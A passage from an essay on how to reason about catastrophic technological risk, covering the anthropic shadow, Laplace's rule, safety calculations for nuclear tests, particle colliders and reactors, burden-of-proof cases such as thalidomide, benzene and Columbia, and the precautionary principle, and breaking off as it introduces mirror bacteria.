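If a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of occurring and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it, the chance that survivors will find one in their past is only about 9 per cent. Survivors will typically find far fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest, and if nobody can survive one, they will find none, however common such catastrophes are. On this view, a long history without extinction is not reassuring, because nobody could have observed anything else.

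The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he accepts that people could never find such a catastrophe in their own past, but he denies that this biases their estimates of risk as survivorship bias would. One way to see how that is possible is to write down the probability of a whole history of *K* ages, in which observers lived through *k* catastrophes:

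$$(PQ)^k\,(1-P)^{K-k}$$

The factor $Q^k$ does not depend on *P*, so if *Q* is known, the factor cancels out of any comparison between values of *P*. The record then favours the same values of *P* as it would have if the catastrophes had been harmless. Survivors see too few catastrophes, but their survival is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel out.

Counting imaginary planets gives the same result. In each age, everyone on a dangerous planet has a 50 per cent chance of being killed by a single catastrophe, and on a safer planet the chance is 1 per cent. If there are 100 planets of each kind, about 90 of the safer ones still have inhabitants after ten ages, but there is only about a 10 per cent chance that any of the dangerous ones do. All the survivors have a clean record, and nearly all of them would be right to find it reassuring, because they live on safer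 planets.

The anthropic shadow reappears only if we divide the probability of the history by the probability of surviving it, as if survival carried no information. This correction is right for an economist who studies only companies that are still trading, because she picked them for having survived, but nobody picked the Earth that way. Philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from their own existence, but Thomas seems to have the better argument.

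His argument succeeds, but it gives Cowen only modest support. It implies that the absence of extinction so far is some evidence, though most of that evidence concerns natural events, or inventions that could not have killed everyone. Smaller disasters and near misses are often more informative, and the anthropic shadow hardly affects them, because people survive to record them.

### Laplace's rule

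The rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a developer's past projects comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It starts from a flat prior for the success rate *s*. After *n* successes in *n* trials, Bayes' rule turns this into a density of $(n+1)s^n$, and the probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of *s* over that density:

$$\int_0^1 s\,(n+1)s^n\,ds = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

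With no trials, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance that the next invention is harmless, the same as Alexander's answer about the bloxors. After a hundred harmless inventions it gives 101/102, which leaves a chance of about 1 per cent that the next one kills everyone. The chance that the next hundred are all harmless is only 101/201, or about one half.

The next table applies the rule to several reference classes. The numbers for major inventions and successor species are Alexander's, and the middle row assumes that only three inventions so far could plausibly have killed most of humanity.

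| What counts as a trial | Record so far | Chance of catastrophe next time |
|---|---|---|
| A major invention | 100, none killed everyone | 1% |
| An invention that could have killed most people | 3, none did | 20% |
| A more intelligent successor species | 12, all wiped out their predecessors | 93% |

Laplace's rule gives no basis for choosing between the rows. It also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, that nobody selected the trials for their results, and that the trials are over. The first assumption is doubtful if inventions are becoming more powerful. The last is a problem for the middle row, because one of its three inventions would be nuclear weapons, and counting them as a success in 2026 is premature while thousands still exist. The rule's flat prior applies the principle of indifference, and with only three cases, much of the 20 per cent comes from that prior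 rather than from history.

Laplace knew that his rule of succession was for people who have nothing else to go on. He applied it to the sunrise, taking 5,000 years of recorded history as 1,826,213 days, and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again. He added that the odds would be far greater for someone who understood what causes the days and the seasons. An astronomer can predict the sunrise without counting past ones, because she knows that the Earth is turning and what it would take to stop it.

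## Calculations that rule a catastrophe out

People sometimes argue that a technology is safe by calculating from theory, rather than from its track record, that a catastrophe is impossible or extremely improbable. If the calculation is right, it is better evidence than any track record, and it is available before the first trial. But the theory, the model and the arithmetic must all be right, and nobody can check the answer by triggering the catastrophe.

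### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start nuclear fusion in the air, which could then spread around the planet. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the American bomb project. Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) called the concern "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination, but Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes him saying decades later that he "didn't believe it from the first minute".

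Teller then worked through the question with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Their report is from 1946, a year after the first test, and the government kept it secret until 1973.

A nuclear reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region releases more energy than it loses. The fuel would be nitrogen, whose nuclei can react and release energy if they collide hard enough. The fast nuclei this produces share their energy with surrounding particles, including electrons. Hot electrons emit radiation, which escapes without keeping the region hot because air is transparent to it. The reaction can therefore spread only if it produces energy faster than the electrons radiate it away.

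Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every direct hit between two nuclei caused a reaction, and that every reaction released as much energy as the most productive plausible one. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees).

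The report used an exaggerated reaction rate to calculate the safety factor of 1.6, which would otherwise be small for a risk to the atmosphere. In laboratory measurements, nitrogen reacted with other particles at no more than about a sixteenth of the rate the report assumed. If nitrogen nuclei react with each other no more readily than that, the factor is about 25. The shuttle engineers' safety factor of three was larger than 1.6 but was much weaker evidence of safety, because it measured how much further unexplained damage could progress.

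The report contained other arguments for safety. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes its summary, which states that only bombs much bigger than any then being considered could reach such temperatures. Such a bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air, and in a volume that large the escaping radiation would hit electrons and carry off still more energy.

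The three physicists thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they admitted a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they wanted more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Their conclusion is more modest than the judgment of Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, that the report refuted the danger "fairly definitively". The physicists gave no probability of catastrophe, so the figure of three in a million that an interviewer later attributed to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, can't have come from them.

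Eight years later, physicists from the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of a nuclear explosion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, which the designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were competent, understood the theory and knew that the stakes were high. But they were trying to predict the yield, so anything they forgot could push the result past their figure. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to find an upper limit and had assumed the worst about the quantity they knew least about, so their conclusion could still hold if they had overlooked some effects.

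### What cosmic rays have already tested

In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory near New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which physicists wrote in response to public fears, considers three ways the collider might destroy the Earth. It might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards and destroy everything. Or it might make a "strangelet", a clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks, and the clump would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

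The main answer to all three fears is that nature has already done the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the atmosphere with more energy than any collider can supply. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, made the comparison for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ particles with at least that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's area in square centimetres and its age in seconds gives

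$$5\times10^{-14}\times 5\times10^{18}\times 1.4\times10^{17}\approx 3.5\times10^{22}$$

Each of the LHC's two main detectors was due to record about 10¹⁷ collisions. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of more than 100,000 such LHC programmes. The Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has survived the equivalent of about a billion.

The cosmic-ray argument relies on a very long record without failures. By the rule of three, the equivalent of a billion harmless collider programmes leaves a risk of at most about three in a billion for the next. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is subject to observer selection, because nobody would be alive to observe their destruction. Distant stars avoid this problem, because people could still notice if black holes or strangelets had consumed them. The argument also doesn't require an understanding of strangelets,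 since cosmic rays should already have made whatever a collider can make.

The cosmic-ray record counts as evidence only if those collisions resemble the ones in a collider, and they differ in one respect. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so the products keep moving in the same direction at almost the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel out, so some of the products may be slow. A fast black hole might pass through the Earth in a twentieth of a second and never return, while a slow one might stay and grow. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge this difference. The cosmic-ray record is therefore much weaker evidence about slow products than about fast ones, for which it is strong.

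### How physicists presented the first bounds

For RHIC, two groups tried to close this gap for strangelets. Dar, De Rújula and colleagues considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where the products can be slow enough for new stars to absorb them. Strangelets produced this way would make stars explode, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do. The group used the observed rate of explosions to set an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance that RHIC would quickly destroy the Earth during its planned ten years. Brookhaven's reviewers based their limits on the survival of the Moon. Their revised limits ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were.

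Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to how both groups described these numbers. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven group said that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their limit amounts to 2 in a billion a year, and at that rate the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be about 63 per cent.

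Kent then multiplied the limits by the world's population of about six billion. A risk of 2 in 100 million gives 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 gives 60,000. He doubted that anyone would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The same calculation gave five deaths a year for the dam, although De Rújula called Kent's multiplication "absurd".

Kent stressed that these are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. The evidence is also consistent with a risk of exactly zero, as current theory implies. To judge whether a bound is reassuring by itself, he suggests asking whether one would go ahead knowing that the risk was as high as the bound. For RHIC, he thought the answer was no.

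After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven group removed the reassuring descriptions and based its case on theoretical arguments against strangelets. He thought this new case might be defensible, but it differed from the one that had helped win approval for the collider. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

### From black holes to white dwarfs

The argument about black holes changed even more. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, traces the changes. In 1999 Brookhaven's reviewers assumed that space has three dimensions and calculated that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 the physicist Steven Giddings and others showed that if space has extra hidden dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at short distances, and the LHC might make a black hole every second. In 2003 a CERN panel accepted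 this but replied that such black holes would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. A year later William Unruh, whose work had supported Hawking's prediction, wrote with a colleague that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes evaporate. He complained when critics of the LHC used the paper, because physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

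*The Black Hole Case* presents this as a pattern in which physicists offer each argument as beyond doubt, then quietly drop it when somebody finds a weakness. This doesn't make a black-hole disaster likely, since people can give several bad arguments for a true conclusion. But the 1999 calculation failed because of an assumption that hardly anyone had thought to question, which is a reason to be cautious about the next argument that looks certain.

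In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) start with the reasons to expect such black holes to evaporate rapidly. Several separate derivations support Hawking's result that black holes radiate. A simpler argument is that if ordinary particles can combine into a black hole, quantum mechanics should allow it to decay back into them, in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

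They then suppose that black holes are stable and don't evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, because the particles that form them are charged. Matter slows charged objects down, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, and both have survived for billions of years. This argument could fail only for stable black holes that lose their charge. But the process that would remove the charge depends on much the same quantum principles as evaporation, so it would be strange for one to happen without the other.

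Giddings and Mangano suppose that this happens anyway. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, so they turn to denser bodies. A white dwarf is the remnant of a star, with about the mass of the Sun packed into the size of the Earth, and the heavier ones would stop even a fast neutral black hole. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars long ago.

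How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity stops being unusually strong and returns to its familiar form. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. These ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies at any distance. In a universe with seven dimensions including time, for example, a black hole would need at least 6 billion years to consume the Earth but at most 80 million to consume a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano list eight suitable white dwarfs, aged from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years.

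Where there was uncertainty, the calculation used pessimistic assumptions: a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. It also required white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields, because a strong field would reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays. Neutron stars are denser still, but their fields are too strong for this test. Some of them orbit another star, however, and cosmic rays that hit the companion could make neutral black holes that then fly into the neutron star unhindered by its field. This gives a further bound, although it depends on what the highest-energy cosmic rays consist of, which astronomers didn't know for certain.

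This argument is much better than the one from 1999 because if an earlier step fails, a later one can still rule out a catastrophe. However, the first two steps both rely on quantum theory near a black hole, so a single mistake could undermine both, whereas the third relies mostly on the ages of stars and the large-scale behaviour of matter. Mangano also worked at CERN and wrote CERN's own review with four others, so the two papers are not independent checks on each other.

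### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of anything they have worked out. Ord and colleagues explain that such a figure can't be taken at face value because it is the probability of catastrophe assuming the argument is sound.

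Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the total probability is the sum over the two cases:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader still thinks a catastrophe unlikely, and gives it another 1 in 1,000. Then

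$$P(X) = 10^{-9}\times 0.999 + 10^{-3}\times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Out of a billion such reports, a million are flawed, and 1,000 of those precede a catastrophe. Among the 999 million sound reports, only about one precedes a catastrophe. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from flawed reports, so lowering the calculated figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴⁰ would hardly change the total.

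Doubt about an argument raises the estimated risk when the calculated figure is one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher. If the calculated figure were 50 per cent, doubt could just as well lower it. Ord and colleagues point out that the formula also applies to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should simply believe the report, the risk is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

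It is harder to say how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues start with a large medical database, where about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted. If every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, according to one statistical model. They regard this as a minimum, since many serious errors never lead to a retraction. They also note that hospital staff, doing simple arithmetic under pressure, get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Physicists have more time to check, so Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation. Dar and colleagues' argument about strangelets took around 30 steps. Even with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3 per cent.

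These rates are only a rough guide. They come from medical papers and drug charts, which may not be comparable to a physics argument that hostile readers have searched for mistakes. Most slips also leave the conclusion unchanged, so the relevant figure is the chance of an error big enough to overturn it. But a calculation can also be wrong when its arithmetic is right. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age, and checking his arithmetic wouldn't have exposed the error, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

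The remaining term, the risk if the argument is flawed, matters just as much, and Ord and colleagues call it the hardest to estimate. A flawed argument is no evidence either way, so this term is roughly the reader's prior probability of the catastrophe, before considering the argument. For the LHC, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that CERN's case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The risk given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument.

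They may have been too cautious, at least about black holes. Even without the argument from white dwarfs, a disaster would require hidden dimensions of a suitable size, black holes that don't evaporate, and some way for them to lose their charge. Few physicists would give that combination a probability as high as 0.15 per cent. But this reply relies on the same physics as the safety case, so a flaw in that physics would weaken both.

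A second argument helps most if it is independent of the first. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. If one in ten flaws in the first argument would also undermine the second, the total risk is about one in ten million, roughly fifty times higher. Floodgates that share a power line have the same problem. A second team can catch arithmetic errors by repeating the calculation, but guarding against a mistake like Kelvin's requires an argument from different premises.

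### Fault trees and reactors

An energy balance does not rule out every serious accident at an ordinary nuclear power station, because a reactor keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after it shuts down. If its cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts. Engineers therefore have to calculate how likely the cooling is to fail.

The first full attempt was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually known as WASH-1400, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology carried out for the American government. The team used event trees, which start from a mishap such as a broken pipe and follow what could happen next, and fault trees, which start from a failure and work back to its possible causes. Suppose that cooling fails if the power supply fails or if both of two pumps fail. If the chance of losing power is 1 in 1,000 and each pump has a 1 in 100 chance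 of failing, then

$$P(\text{cooling fails}) \approx 0.001 + 0.01\times 0.01 = 0.0011$$

The tree is useful even if the numbers are rough, because it shows that better pumps would hardly help while the power supply is so unreliable. But the result includes only the causes somebody thought of. If a careless repair could disable both pumps, and the chance of that is also 1 in 1,000, the true figure is nearly double the calculated one. In March 1975, while the team was finishing its work, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the cables of several safety systems at once.

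WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary, and two months later a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

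By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts was about 0.7. There had been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If these were independent, the chance of at least five at that rate would be about 1 in 1,000. But a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, and counting them as one event raises the chance to about 4 per cent. The record is therefore evidence that the melt rate of the world's reactors was higher than WASH-1400's figure, but weaker evidence than five independent melts would be.

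Risk analysts reply that Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors and never meant its figure to cover a Soviet design like Chernobyl's or a plant on a coast prone to tsunamis. This is fair, but anyone who accepts it can't also cite the figure as evidence about reactors in general.

They also point out that the method found real weaknesses. WASH-1400 drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes when regulators were focused on the sudden break of a large pipe, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved both. For this reason, many analysts would use the trees to find the weakest part of a plant or to compare two designs, and put little weight on the total. That is a sensible use, but it means no longer claiming that the calculation shows a catastrophe to be sufficiently improbable.

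Analysts can say that Fukushima's operator ignored a calculation. In 2008 the company's own engineers estimated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, far above what the plant could withstand, and the company put off acting on the estimate. This defends the engineers' estimate but not a low calculated risk for the plant, because calculating such a figure means assuming that the people in charge will respond to warnings.

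### Why airliners are different

Supporters of nuclear power sometimes answer such doubts by pointing to aircraft. John Downer, a British sociologist of technology, describes a manager involved in Chinese infrastructure who argued that the practices that made air travel safe would do the same for reactors. Downer thinks this argument gets the comparison wrong.

Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that tests and models can never establish the extreme reliability people demand of their most dangerous machines, because undetectable errors can survive even the most rigorous assessment. Jet airliners nevertheless achieve that reliability. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he discusses a panel that blew out of a Boeing aircraft in flight. Only luck prevented deaths, but he notes that failures of any kind are extremely uncommon in modern jetliners.

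He argues that the knowledge comes from experience with aircraft in service. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft, investigators study what goes wrong, and manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of what they learned from the last model still applies to the next. In 1988 a large part of the roof tore off an old Boeing 737 over Hawaii. Engineers had believed that a crack in the fuselage would stop before it became dangerous, but many small cracks had joined up. One person died, the aircraft landed, and the industry changed how it inspects old aircraft.

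Reactors have far less operating experience than jet airliners. The 14,500 reactor-years before Fukushima come to about 127 million hours, which the world's jet airliners fly in roughly two years. By the rule of three, confirming a core melt rate below 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or about 136 years with 440 reactors. The reactors would also have to stay much the same throughout.

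Without such a record, regulators have to rely on analysis, much of which depends on redundancy, the use of backup systems. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that redundancy shapes how regulators judge all complex machines. It lets an engineer multiply two modest failure probabilities that tests can support to get one too small to confirm by testing, so the result again depends on whether the systems fail independently.

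Downer argues that people can't know reactors to be as safe as calculated, which doesn't imply that reactors are unsafe. His argument also explains how aviation can lose its advantage. When Boeing added new flight-control software to the 737 MAX, decades of experience with the 737 provided little evidence about the software's safety, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Risk analysts can answer that a reactor is not entirely new either. Its pumps and valves have long records, and near misses provide data without a disaster. Since 1979 the American regulator has tracked events that could have led to a core melt, as the Lewis group had urged. These data narrow the gap with aviation, but analysts still face Häfele's problem of reasoning from the parts to the whole plant.

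Designers can also make the calculation easier to trust. Some newer reactors keep water in tanks above the core, so that gravity and natural circulation carry away heat for the first few days of an accident without pumps or outside power. An engineer can compare the heat the fuel produces with the heat the water removes, much as Teller and his colleagues compared energy gains and losses in the air, and can test the cooling without melting the fuel. The cooling still depends on the valves opening and the tanks being full.

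## Who has to prove what: the burden of proof

Most disputes about whether a technology is safe leave some questions unanswered, and somebody has to decide what to do anyway. The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side has to produce the evidence and which side loses if nobody does.

In a criminal trial, the jury acquits if the prosecution hasn't proved its case, so an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. Courts accept the risk of freeing guilty people because they think convicting innocent ones is worse. Someone who argues that a technology will stay under control because nobody has proved that it will end in catastrophe is putting the burden of proof on the people who warn about it, as a court puts it on the prosecution. They usually don't mention that this is a choice. It may be the right choice, but justifying it requires comparing how bad it would be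 to release a harmful technology with how bad it would be to hold back a harmless one.

Suppose companies want to sell 1,000 new chemicals, of which 100 are harmful. Tests show whether 600 of them are harmful but are inconclusive for the other 400, of which 40 are harmful and 360 harmless. Allowing companies to sell these 400 would expose people to the 40 harmful ones, while keeping them off the market would deprive people of the 360 harmless ones. Keeping all 400 off the market is the better rule if a harmful chemical does, on average, more than nine times as much damage as a harmless one does good.

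The rule also affects how many questions about safety go unanswered. If a company may sell a chemical until somebody proves it harmful, the company has little to gain from testing it and could lose the product if the tests find harm. If the company must first show that the chemical is safe, it can't earn anything from it until the tests are done.

### Drugs, chemicals and benzene

In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made manufacturers submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

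In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly returned it as incomplete. If the FDA had been required to prove harm, she would have had no grounds to stop the drug, because nobody had yet shown that it harmed unborn children. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to severe limb defects. It injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States, where the company had distributed it for trials. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

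A new drug now stays off the market while nobody knows whether it is safe. This delays some drugs that would have saved lives. The resulting deaths are harder to notice than the injuries from a bad drug, because nobody can say which patients an unapproved drug would have saved.

The European Union moved its chemicals rules in the same direction with the REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007. Under the old rules, public authorities had to find out which of the about 100,000 substances on the market since before late 1981 were dangerous, and they selected only about 140 for full assessment. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year cannot sell it in the EU without registering it and providing data on its hazards. Larger quantities require more tests.

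REACH only partly reverses the burden of proof. For substances on a special list of the most worrying ones, a company must apply for permission and show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. But to restrict other registered substances, the authorities generally still have to show an unacceptable risk. When nobody knows whether a registered chemical is harmful, companies can usually go on selling it, though they have had to do some of the research.

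American law on workplace chemicals puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to treat no level of a carcinogen as safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as feasible. OSHA had also said that it was impossible to estimate the danger at low levels, even roughly. According to *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits*, a note in the Environmental Law Reporter, an appeals court struck down the new limit because OSHA hadn't specified the risk, and therefore the benefit of reducing it.

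In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the US Supreme Court agreed that the limit was invalid. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that OSHA had to show it was at least more likely than not that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presented a significant risk. He thought OSHA had exceeded its power by leaving the proof to industry. He added that the agency did not have to wait for deaths and could make cautious assumptions when interpreting the data. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Warren Burger warned against "extravagant and comprehensive regulation" when there is little evidence of a risk, as quoted in Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

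Marshall was right that workers would bear the risk while the evidence was uncertain. The benzene limit stayed at 10 parts per million until 1987, when OSHA brought back the limit of 1, this time with a risk estimate that it had once called impossible to make. The estimate was far above 1 death in 1,000 workers, a level that Stevens had suggested a reasonable person might consider significant. The ruling led to better evidence, but until the limit changed, workers could legally be exposed to ten times as much benzene as OSHA had wanted to allow.

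The regulation of dust in cottonseed oil mills suggests a way to reduce that problem. According to a US Department of Justice brief, all the medical experts agreed that the dust had some biological activity like that of the dust in cotton textile mills, and all recommended medical surveillance of the workers, partly to find out how large the risk was. In 1985 OSHA applied the benzene ruling and found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower exposure limits. But it still required employers to carry out the surveillance, and an appeals court upheld the requirement. OSHA could thus make employers collect evidence about a risk without first proving that the risk was significant.

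### Columbia

An organisation with a sensible rule about who must prove what can reverse it without noticing. At NASA, the people who want to launch a spacecraft are supposed to show that it is safe to fly. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing. The engineers asked to assess the damage could not tell from the launch film how bad it was, so they estimated it with a model that NASA had calibrated on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller.

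The engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and people at NASA made three requests for pictures. Managers wanted to know whether there was a mandatory need for them. To demonstrate that need, the engineers had to show that the damage was serious, which they couldn't do without the pictures. No pictures were taken. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

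The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the attitudes of the shuttle programme's managers and engineers "clearly overconfident". It also found that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, a reversal of the normal requirement to prove that it was safe. Engineers who opposed the launch of Challenger in 1986 had described the same reversal.

The managers' lack of evidence of damage was almost worthless as a sign of safety, because nobody had looked at the wing. Taking pictures would have required few resources. If they had shown the damage early enough, NASA might have been able to send another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue the crew, a mission the board later judged difficult but feasible. Even someone who thought the foam was probably harmless had good reason to ask for pictures.

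### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties deal with missing evidence through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed on a weak version, under which they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version doesn't oblige anyone to act or settle who has to produce the evidence. A government could accept it and still require the regulator to show a significant risk, as the Supreme Court did with benzene, because showing a significant risk takes much less than full certainty.

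In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a strong version of the precautionary principle. They wrote that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect, and those who propose the activity should bear the burden of proof. LITFL prefers this precautionary approach to Kehoe's defence of leaded petrol, but notes that the approach is not enough to make a decision, because claims about benefits need evidence too.

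The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a stronger objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the strong version forbids every option because precautions are dangerous too. Closing nuclear power stations may lead a country to burn more coal, which pollutes the air and kills people. Keeping a drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe may kill patients who needed it. If any threat of harm is enough to forbid an action, it is also enough to forbid the precaution and doing nothing. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they look at only some risks, usually the vivid ones or those that come from changing something.

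The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by restricting the principle to cases in which it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Adapting conditions from John Rawls, he required that people have no reliable probabilities, that they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and that the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. He added that these outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can stop a technology by inventing a disaster it might cause. Under these conditions the principle does not forbid both action and inaction, because it applies only when caution has a tolerable worst outcome. But deciding which outcomes are realistic takes at least a rough judgement of probability, and the principle was supposed to work without reliable probabilities.

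Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), applies the same test to a precaution as to the danger it is meant to prevent. Suppose a government wants to ban a pesticide because scientists have described a plausible way for it to wipe out bees. The government must also ask whether they have described an equally plausible way for the ban to cause something as bad, such as a famine. If they haven't, the precautionary principle supports the ban. If they have, the government needs a different precaution or a different threshold of evidence. Among the precautions that pass, it should prefer the cheaper ones.

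Sunstein's objection works against the Wingspread wording, which sets no threshold for how serious or plausible a threat must be. It works less well against Gardiner and Steel, who both set one. Much depends on the threshold in Steel's version, and someone who dislikes a technology could choose one that gives the result they want, but other people can at least see the threshold and argue about it. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided people also count what the precautions cost.

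### Mirror bacteria

The case for banning mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make, comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth almost always uses the same one. Its proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA of "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. It couldn't evolve from existing life, which can't reverse all its molecules at once, so somebody would have to build it.

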